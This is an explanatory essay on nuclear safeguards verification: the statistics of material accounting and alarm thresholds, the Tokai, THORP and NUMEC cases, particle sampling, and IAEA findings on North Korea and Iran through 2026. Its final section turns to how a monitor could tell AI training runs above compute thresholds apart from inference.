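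At a site that only stores whole items, any MUF other than zero points to a mistake or a missing item. In a bulk-handling plant, the MUF is practically never zero, because every term in it is a measurement with some error. Nuclear Engineering International gives typical errors of 1 to 10 percent for instruments that measure radiation from outside a container and 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis of a sample. Some material also goes unmeasured. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training manual, lists material stuck in pipes and ducts, hard-to-measure waste streams, and ordinary operating losses.

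### When a gap becomes an alarm

Accountants estimate the error in each term and combine these into sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give the MUF. If the errors are independent,

sigma-MUF = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing).

In the example above, an error of 0.5 percent in each term gives a sigma-MUF of about 3.6 kg, so measurement error alone could easily explain a gap of 3 kg.

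To set an alarm threshold, suppose first that nobody has removed anything. Over many balances the MUF then scatters around zero in a bell curve, and only 5 percent of results fall more than 1.645 sigma above zero. A threshold at that point gives a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Now suppose that someone has removed an amount L. The curve keeps its width but centres on L. For 95 percent of the results to lie above the threshold, L has to be another 1.645 sigma beyond it:

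L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma.

Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1 percent, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, as saying that a 1 percent error at this scale would mean an uncertainty of 80 kg. If that is one standard deviation, the alarm threshold is 132 kg, and inspectors would detect a loss of 263 kg 95 percent of the time. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kg for plutonium. A loss would therefore have to reach about 33 significant quantities before inspectors could reliably detect it.

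Smaller losses sometimes cause an alarm too. The chance is 50 percent for 132 kg but only about 6 percent for 8 kg, hardly more than the 5 percent chance when nothing is missing. Moving the alarm threshold does little to widen that gap. Accountants usually set the threshold between 2 and 3 sigma, according to Burr, Bonner and colleagues in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*.

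| Alarm threshold | False alarm rate | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 sigma (67 kg) | 20% | 199 kg | 23% |
| 1.645 sigma (132 kg) | 5% | 263 kg | 6% |
| 2 sigma (160 kg) | 2.3% | 292 kg | 3% |
| 3 sigma (240 kg) | 0.1% | 372 kg | 0.2% |

The physicist Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has called for a more sensitive alarm. His paper *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) argued that people had come to tolerate false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and should tolerate more of them at plutonium plants. But even if a false alarm in every fifth balance were acceptable, inspectors would still miss a loss of 8 kg more than three times in four, because the measurements are too coarse. Kuperman and his co-authors,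 who include Lyman, also warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

Sigma-MUF is an estimate and can be too low. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes "dark uncertainty", the extra error that appears when inspectors compare real measurements but is missing from calculations based on the physics of the instrument. For one method of measuring enriched uranium, calculations put the random error at 1 percent or less, but comparisons on drums of uranium oxide gave 2 to 4 percent. If the true sigma is twice the estimate, a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms will give about 20 percent.

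Even with a correct sigma, most alarms will be false if diversions are as rare as secret nuclear tests. Suppose inspectors close 25 balances a year at a 5 percent false alarm rate, and a diversion large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detection happens once in 20 years. In those 20 years they would get about 25 false alarms and one real alarm.

### Where the detection goals came from

The standard safeguards agreement under the treaty commits the IAEA to the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, but does not define "timely" or "significant." The IAEA left that to a group of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which proposed figures for both in 1977. Its guidelines also called for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate below 5 percent.

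| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

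Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, stresses that the experts offered these figures, and the IAEA accepted them, as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. They are not binding, so a plant that misses the goals breaks no rule, and neither does the IAEA. Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, thought the goals too lax. The council had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut to about an eighth of their present size. Cochran also found it puzzling that the IAEA allows a month to detect the loss of plutonium metal that a state could turn into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. A month is also too short for diplomacy to work after an alarm.

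Some plants could realistically meet the goals. With one material balance a year and a 1 percent error, a reprocessing plant could meet the plutonium goal if it separated no more than about 240 kg a year, about 3 percent of the output in the Rokkasho example. The uranium goal is easier to meet because the IAEA expects an error of only 0.2 percent at enrichment plants and the significant quantity is larger. By the same formula, an enrichment plant could meet its goal while processing about 11,400 kg of uranium-235 a year, the amount in some 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium.

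A material balance covers only the uranium that the operator has declared, so an enrichment plant's accounts could still balance if it secretly processed undeclared uranium. The plant might also secretly enrich uranium to weapons grade, which inspectors look for by taking environmental samples.

The IAEA now adapts its goals to each country. Where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may allow more time for detection and inspect some plants less intensively. Outsiders can no longer see how often it meets the goals. FDD (2017), a book from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says the guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but that the IAEA's yearly implementation report has stopped giving the results.

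### Sudden losses and slow ones

Closing the balance more often makes sigma smaller, because less material passes through the plant between one stocktaking and the next. In the Rokkasho example, about 154 kg of plutonium passes through each week. If the error is still 1 percent, the weekly sigma is 1.5 kg and inspectors would reliably detect a loss of about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. But weekly balances mean 52 tests a year, and a 5 percent false alarm rate on each test would produce two or three false alarms a year. Cutting that rate to 0.1 percent brings the expected number back to about one in 20 years and raises the detectable loss to 7.3 kg, still just within the goal.

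This gain applies only to an abrupt diversion, in which someone removes the material all at once. If 8 kg disappears evenly over a year, each week's loss is about 0.15 kg, a tenth of the weekly sigma. Adding up the weekly results does not help. Each week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, so the inventory measurements in between cancel out and the sum equals the MUF from a single yearly balance. If the 1 percent error is a bias, it also adds up to 80 kg over the year.

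The statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech proved a general version of this, as Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains. When nobody knows the pattern of a slow loss in advance, no combination of shorter balances detects the loss better than one balance over the whole period at the same false alarm rate. Dividing the plant into smaller accounting areas does not improve detection either. However, shorter periods and smaller areas do help investigators determine when and where material went missing.

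Analysts who do not know whether to expect a sudden loss or a slow one can use sequential tests, which evaluate each new balance together with earlier ones. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the manual for a Sandia accounting program, describes several. The simplest adds up all the MUFs so far. It detects slow losses well when they begin early in the series, but less well when they begin late, because the total already contains a lot of accumulated error.

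A more flexible method first subtracts from each MUF the part that can be predicted from earlier balances, because an error in a closing inventory that makes one MUF too high makes the next too low. It then applies Page's test, a running total that is reduced by a small allowance at each step but never falls below zero, so a long quiet period does not offset a later loss. Shoman reports that the method works well for a wide range of loss patterns. It is a sensible compromise, but Avenhaus and Jaech's result for slow losses still applies.

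Weekly balances are also difficult in practice. For a full stocktaking, workers have to stop the process and clean out the equipment, which takes about a week at a large plant. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this by estimating the material in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, but the estimates can be poor. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6 percent for one such system at Rokkasho. If the equipment held 100 kg of plutonium (an invented figure), independent errors of 6 percent at the start and end of the week would raise the loss that inspectors could reliably detect from 5 kg to about 28 kg.

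### Miller's criticism and the case for cameras and seals

Marvin Miller of MIT made the best-known case against relying on these accounts in 1990. Lyman reports Miller's calculation that, at a plant the size of Rokkasho with yearly balances and a 1 percent error, the smallest loss inspectors could expect to detect was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly below 263 kg because it corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Miller concluded that, for both technical and political reasons, the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants. He still thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by those goals. Strict international standards would also push countries to guard against theft by their own workers.

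The alarm would go off at a measured gap of about 123 kg, and an actual loss of 246 kg would set it off 95 percent of the time. Lyman slightly overstates this result in writing that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could be 95 percent certain that it had happened. How certain anyone could be of a diversion after an alarm depends on how common diversions are.

The IAEA did not dispute the arithmetic. It had already adopted a looser standard based on what accountants could detect at a given plant. The IAEA dropped that standard from the criteria it issued in 1991, and Lyman suspects that the omission helped conceal how weak the accounts were.

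Lyman reached the same conclusion when he revisited the question in 2005 and, with Kuperman and Sokolow, in 2014. One of their arguments is weak because it treats the IAEA's unchanged 1 percent figure for reprocessing plants as a sign that measurement has hardly improved. According to the glossary, that figure dates from the 1970s and describes what plants can achieve in normal operation. The IAEA lists target values for individual measurements separately and updates them regularly. Johnson provided better evidence in 2006, saying that even an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent at Rokkasho would leave the system far from the goal. At 8,000 kg a year, the reliably detectable loss would then be between 184 and 211 kg. To meet the goal with a yearly balance, the error would have to shrink by a further factor of 23 to 26.

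Defenders can accept all this and reply that accounting is only one layer of safeguards. Anyone diverting plutonium has to move it out of the plant, and inspectors can watch the routes. They put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the pools where spent fuel waits for processing. Instruments that monitor the level and contents of tanks can reveal undeclared transfers. Johnson thought large plants needed such additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during short-notice random visits.

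If surveillance has an 80 percent chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg, and the yearly balance independently has a 6 percent chance, together they have an 81 percent chance. In this rough example, nearly all the protection against a small diversion comes from surveillance. The accounts mainly limit how much could disappear if surveillance failed.

The main weakness in the reply is that the 80 percent figure is invented. Analysts can calculate the chance that a balance will detect a given loss, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the cameras and seals at a real plant. Kuperman and colleagues add that inspectors cannot watch much of a reprocessing plant with such equipment because it has too many pipes, valves and pumps. Surveillance also depends on access. The team that designed the Rokkasho system named open cooperation among the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most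 important factor in its success, but a state diverting plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate openly. Even in Japan, the IAEA agreed to share an on-site laboratory with the operator to save money, which creates an opportunity for tampering.

The reply is reasonable for a cooperative country and much less reassuring for a hostile one. Miller's conclusion about the accounts themselves still stands.

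### Checking the operator's figures

The discussion so far assumes that the operator has not falsified its records. A company guarding against theft by its workers can usually trust its own accounts, but the IAEA has to consider that the operator may be helping the state divert material. Falsifying records is a known form of evasion, and it can make the MUF look normal when material is missing.

Inspectors therefore measure some of the material themselves. They group similar containers, choose some at random and compare their results with the operator's. Suppose a store holds 200 containers and the records for 10 of them are badly wrong. If inspectors measure 50 containers, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those 10. If only one record is wrong, the chance of picking it is 25 percent.

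Once inspectors have picked the right container, they still have to notice the discrepancy, which is harder when the discrepancy is small. They often use portable detectors that are less accurate than the operator's laboratory. As Bonner and colleagues describe, inspectors test the differences between their measurements and the operator's figures both for each container and on average, since a shortfall too small to detect in any one container may be detectable across many. An average difference can also come from a badly calibrated instrument, so it does not prove fraud.

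### Plutonium that was still in the plant

Japan has had several large gaps with ordinary causes. A MOX fuel plant at Tokai began operating in 1988, and plutonium powder soon started collecting in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle the material. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities.

The operator, PNC, had worked with Los Alamos on a system to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes, but the system's error was about 15 percent. On 69 kg that is about 10 kg, so even if the system measured the full 69 kg, the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. The IAEA asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC refused. The dispute became public only in 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, disclosed it. PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out or replaced the equipment at a cost of $100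 million, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

The physical search was far more informative than further statistical analysis would have been. But it took more than two years from the disclosure, while the detection goal was one month, and the remaining amount could still have exceeded a significant quantity.

The other large gap at Tokai was in the reprocessing plant, which started up in 1977. In January 2003 Japan announced that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel sent there should have contained. A few months later it accounted for most of the difference:

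| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal casing of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The original gap of 206 kg was nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed, which implies a total of about 7,000 kg. If sigma is 1 percent of that total, or 70 kg, the original gap was about 2.9 sigma, near the top of the usual range for an alarm threshold, and the remaining 59 kg is less than 1 sigma. The alarm was justified in the sense that the accounts were wrong, but nothing suggests that anybody took the plutonium. Lyman doubts that Japan could know the individual amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and fuel casings is hard to measure. The objection is fair, because an explanation based on poor measurements can make a gap look smaller without settling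 where the material went.

The IAEA has never accused Japan of withholding access in order to divert plutonium. Lyman criticises the agency's general reluctance to treat unresolved accounting gaps as violations. But a gap is weak evidence of a violation when the missing plutonium may well be powder left in a glovebox. At Tokai, the IAEA would have done better to insist sooner on opening the equipment than to declare a violation.

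Plants can also hold more nuclear material than their operators think. When a MOX plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 workers had recovered 22 kg, and the French atomic energy commission expected the total to reach 39 kg. If someone had removed the extra plutonium earlier, the operator's estimate would not have revealed the loss.

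A leak at THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, showed how long material accounting can take to reveal a large loss, even when nobody is trying to hide it. In 2004, a pipe feeding one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material began to leak. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped, containing 19 tonnes of uranium and, by Lyman's figures, 190 kg of plutonium. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, the plant's safeguards staff noticed an unusual difference between the plutonium expected from the fuel and the amount measured. Staff confirmed the leak a month later.

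The accounts did raise the first suspicion, before the safety instruments, several of which were not working. But they took many times longer than the one-month goal, even though the loss was nearly 24 significant quantities. With a sigma of 80 kg, as in the Rokkasho example, a yearly balance would miss a loss of that size about one time in four.

THORP was supposed to do much better than a yearly balance. In 2001 its operator, BNFL, and Euratom, the European body that inspected it, described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". After the leak, BNFL said the accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. Euratom had its own access to the plant's data, but Lyman found no sign that it had noticed the loss any earlier than BNFL. A method's performance on paper is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people will act on its results.

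### Uranium that never turned up

The NUMEC case is still unresolved. From the late 1950s, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation processed highly enriched uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania, much of it for the US government. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, could not trace nearly 100 kg of it, enough for several bombs. The company blamed processing losses and waste, and paid the government for the missing uranium. Investigators had some of the company's buried waste dug up but found only a small part of the missing uranium.

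Some CIA officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. The company's founder denied any diversion, and nobody was charged. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed years of investigations and could not establish what had happened.

At the Tokai MOX plant, 206 kg of plutonium was missing from the accounts, and workers recovered most of it when they opened the equipment. At NUMEC, the search left most of the gap in the uranium accounts unexplained, and separate intelligence pointed to a possible recipient. These findings, rather than the size of the gap, make a diversion more plausible at NUMEC, but uranium could also have left through drains, ventilation and waste that nobody had measured properly. The original records and measurements were too poor for later investigators to work out how large the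 ordinary losses had been, so they could not tell how much uranium, if any, someone had stolen.

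## Uranium and plutonium traces as evidence: North Korea and Iran

A secret plant would leave no gap in the material accounts, so IAEA inspectors also look for such plants by collecting dust. Handling nuclear material releases particles too small to see, which settle on floors, walls and equipment and can stay there for years.

According to the IAEA, swipe sampling dates from the 1990s, when inspectors could not take ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear facility in Iraq and wiped items from the site with cotton towels instead. Inspectors now take swipe samples with squares of clean cotton cloth.

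### What a speck of dust can show

Laboratories look mainly at isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in mass. Natural uranium contains about 0.71 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. A particle that is 60 percent uranium-235 must therefore have come from an enrichment plant somewhere.

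Analysts examine a swipe in two ways. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole swipe and measure its average composition. In particle analysis, they pick out single grains, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure each one. Suppose a swipe holds 999 grains of natural uranium and one grain of the same size enriched to 60 percent. The average would be 0.77 percent, barely above natural uranium, but particle analysis would find the enriched grain. According to the IAEA, particle analysis can also indicate whether the material has been in a reactor, how it was made and how old it is.

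The instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram. A uranium oxide grain one thousandth of a millimetre wide weighs about six trillionths of a gram, so one gram could make more than 150 billion of them. Cleaning a building therefore seldom removes every trace. An innocent site can also test positive, because a few grains may arrive on a worker's clothes, on second-hand equipment or on an inspector.

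To avoid contaminating samples, inspectors work in teams of at least two, and only one touches the sampling cloth. The IAEA assembles the sampling kits in a clean room, and the team takes a check sample before starting. Inspectors also record a plant's usual mix of particles, its baseline signature, so they can recognise new particles later. These steps do not show whether particles already on a surface got there innocently. A grain of enriched uranium shows that someone enriched uranium, but not where or how much.

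The IAEA analyses more than 400 environmental samples a year and has collected about 15,000 in 84 countries. A false alarm rate can't be calculated from these totals, because they don't show how many samples contained particles that conflicted with a state's declarations, or how many of those conflicts had an innocent cause.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and on 4 May it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included a nearly finished reprocessing plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, roughly 1 percent of a significant quantity.

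Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste solutions that North Korea said came from this one campaign. The two had different mixes of plutonium isotopes. The mix depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so it should have been the same in both if the declaration was correct.

The plutonium also contained a clock. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, the time since separation in years is approximately

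t = 20.6 × ln(1 + R).

A ratio of 0.05 corresponds to about one year, 0.10 to about two years and 0.16 to about three. The North Korean samples indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Dating plutonium by its americium content can give the wrong age. An equal mixture of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium has an americium-to-plutonium ratio of about 0.10 and looks like a single two-year-old batch, so analysts need to test samples from different places or individual particles. Plutonium also looks older than it is if workers removed the americium incompletely. But leftover americium could not explain why the waste and the product had different proportions of plutonium isotopes, and this separate evidence made the case much stronger.

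The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says only that the analysis suggested North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The samples could not show whether this was a few grams or several kilograms, so inspectors needed to measure more of the waste. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of a type used to store nuclear waste. Someone had tried to disguise them, partly by planting trees. North Korea said they were military buildings and refused access.

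In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits when the agency doesn't have enough information. The IAEA had never before requested one over suspected undeclared material. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member governments, found North Korea in non-compliance. The agency told the UN Security Council that it also could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material.

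The samples only had to be good enough to justify an inspection, because North Korea's refusal to allow one was a breach that everyone could see. The Board did not need to find that North Korea had made a bomb, or even that it had diverted plutonium, and it made no such finding. If the Board had waited for proof of how much plutonium was missing, North Korea could have prevented a finding indefinitely by keeping the two sites closed.

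The finding did not establish how much undeclared plutonium North Korea had. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993, but in December the IAEA reported that safeguards there had deteriorated further. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence about the fuel's history. American intelligence agencies thought the undeclared plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs. Three decades after the first inspections, and after North Korea had tested six nuclear weapons, the IAEA (2022) still could not verify that the country's declarations were correct and complete.

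### From a question to a finding

The IAEA has a graded vocabulary for suspicion, and different people decide at each step.

| Step | What it means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question or inconsistency | The state's declarations do not fit other information | IAEA staff, who ask the state to explain |
| Possible anomaly | Diversion might explain what inspectors found, or something prevents them from reaching a conclusion | IAEA staff |
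| Special inspection | The available information, including the state's explanations, is not enough | The director general asks, and the Board can call it essential and urgent |
| Inability to give assurance | The agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted material | The director general reports it, and the Board can make it a formal finding |
| Non-compliance | The state has broken its safeguards agreement | The Board, by vote |
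| Report to the Security Council | Other states may impose penalties | The Board sends the report, and the Council decides what to do |

The IAEA uses the narrower term "discrepancy" for records that conflict with each other or with what inspectors see. If nobody can find an innocent cause, the agency may conclude that declared material is missing. It counts refused access, or a question that remains unresolved after follow-up, as a possible anomaly.

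IAEA staff take the first steps on technical grounds. The Board's 35 members are governments, and they vote with their alliances in mind as well as the evidence. A simple majority is enough, and abstentions do not count.

No step has a stated probability. "Inability to give assurance" means that inspectors don't know whether material was diverted. Reading it as "probably diverted" would be a mistake, much like the American mistake about Soviet tests. But a state under safeguards has promised to give inspectors information and access, so if they don't know because the state refused to provide these, the refusal is itself a breach.

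### Contaminated centrifuges in Iran

In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant. They also wanted to take swipe samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had worked on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran delayed them for months and renovated the building before letting them take the samples in August. Those samples also contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

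Iran denied producing the material and said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. This explanation was convenient, and it contradicted Iran's earlier claim to have developed its centrifuges without foreign help. But inspectors could test it, because particles from a supplier's plant should match those on other parts from that supplier in isotopic composition. The parts had come through the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and in 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some of its own centrifuge components to swipe for particles.

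In September 2005 the IAEA reported that the results supported, on balance, Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium. It could not account for all the particles, and the origin of the low-enriched ones was especially uncertain. A 2003 accusation that Iran had secretly produced weapons material would probably have been wrong.

Yet the investigation uncovered real violations. Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye, tried to enrich uranium with lasers, separated a little plutonium and failed to declare uranium it had imported in 1991. Because of these violations, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. It reported Iran to the Security Council the following February, and the Council later imposed sanctions.

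The particles therefore gave the IAEA good reason to ask questions but little basis for an accusation. Tracing their source took two years and depended on centrifuge parts from Pakistan, which had its own reasons to keep its enrichment programme secret. Without those parts, the IAEA could not have confirmed or rejected Iran's explanation.

### Particles at 83.7 percent

By 2023 Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60 percent, so the dispute was about how highly it was enriching. In January inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow, an underground plant, found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Swipe samples taken there the next day contained uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade.

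Iran called this an unintended fluctuation. Enrichment can briefly overshoot when operators start up a group of centrifuges or change the container that feeds them. Iran might also have deliberately tried to enrich further. Either could leave a few particles at 83.7 percent, so the particles alone were little help in telling which had happened.

The quantity of material was more informative, since deliberate production should leave a stock. Inspectors found no accumulation of uranium enriched above 60 percent. In May 2023 the IAEA reported that the available information was not inconsistent with Iran's account, which is weaker than confirming it, and that it had no further questions at that stage. A short trial run would also have left particles but no stock, so the evidence does not rule one out, though it gives no good reason to believe one took place.

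The undeclared change to the equipment was a separate matter, and on that the evidence was clear. Iran should have told the IAEA beforehand.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

From 2019, inspectors also took swipe samples at places in Iran that the country had not declared as nuclear sites. They found particles of processed uranium at three, including a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and were investigating a fourth because of other evidence. In 2021 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Board that questions about all four were still unresolved after about two years, according to the International Crisis Group.

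Contamination is a less plausible explanation at the warehouse than at Natanz, because a site with no declared nuclear work should have none of an enrichment plant's many ordinary sources of uranium dust. Iran suggested that saboteurs had planted the particles. Careful sampling cannot rule this out, because it protects a swipe only from the moment an inspector takes it, but the IAEA did not find Iran's explanations credible.

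In a comprehensive assessment shortly before the Board met in June 2025, the IAEA concluded that three of the four locations had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no credible sign that such a programme was still under way. It could not establish whether the uranium involved had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards.

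The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It charged Iran with failing to declare material and activities and failing to cooperate with the investigation, not with building a bomb.

Iran rejects this reasoning. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued that the agency's statute requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material, and that the Board closed the file on Iran's past activities in 2015. The demand for credible evidence is fair, but a state can breach its agreement without diverting anything, for example by failing to declare a site. The lack of any reported diversion also has little bearing on uranium that never entered the accounts, and closing the file in 2015 doesn't refute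 evidence that inspectors collected from 2019 onwards.

### Eighteen months without access

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined in. At the end of the month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the law cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

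Grossi told the Board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged (IAEA (2025)), but they had not returned to the bombed ones. A second war broke out on 28 February 2026. The agency stopped all its inspections in Iran that month and did not resume any until about the start of June, when inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor (IAEA (2026)).

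The agency has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors normally measure material once, then rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved it. After a long enough break in that record, the old measurement no longer shows what is there, and inspectors have to measure again. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

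On the day of the non-compliance vote, Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. The IAEA had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

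On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Accounts differ on why. Stephanie Liechtenstein's Associated Press report, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), traces the vote to the uranium particles and the non-compliance finding of June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) links it to Iran's refusal to give inspectors access since the bombing, and dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026. The Board did adopt another resolution on Iran in June 2026, so there may have been two decisions.

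Because of this difference, Iran's main defence can answer only part of the case. Najafi told the Board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them, because safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" during a war. He pointed out that the IAEA had also withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. This is a serious argument for the months of fighting in 2026, but a weaker one for the previous autumn, when inspectors were working elsewhere in Iran. It cannot excuse Iran's failure to explain particles that inspectors had found before the bombing began.

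The European Union replied in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances and that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. But even without technical obstacles, a site could be attacked again. Iran could still give the IAEA an updated account of where its uranium is without anyone entering a bombed tunnel, though it might fear that the information would help an attacker.

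Neither side had changed its position much by late November. Iran told the agency that it was committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed, but that talks about inspections could not proceed under American threats (Associated Press (2026), *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any penalty.

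Even if inspectors return, they may not be able to determine what happened to the uranium. A shortfall of about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent would equal one significant quantity. That would be alarming in an undamaged store, but in a collapsed tunnel it could also mean that some containers had burst or lay under rubble that nobody could clear.

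## Telling prohibited AI training from permitted computing

Enriching uranium leaves telltale particles behind, but computing leaves no such residue. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work can train a model in the morning and use it to answer customers' questions in the afternoon. To enforce a limit on training, a monitor has to work out whether a chip is training a model or answering questions, usually from indirect signs such as its power draw, and then how much training it is doing.

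### What would be prohibited

Existing rules attach duties to large training runs but do not ban them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The United States had a reporting rule for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until it rescinded the rule in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

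Some proposals go further, such as an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It would restrict or ban training above set thresholds but allow inference, which means running an already trained model. A prohibited run would be a computation that sets or updates a model's weights and uses more FLOP than the limit. The monitor would have to show both that the computation was training and that it exceeded the limit, much as monitors of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had to identify an explosion and then measure it.

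For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate the size of a run in advance:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Running the finished model takes only about 2 × N operations per token, but a popular service handles a great many tokens. After 50 trillion of them, it would have used 10²⁵ FLOP without changing a single weight. A monitor who only counted operations would therefore mistake a busy chatbot for a large training run.

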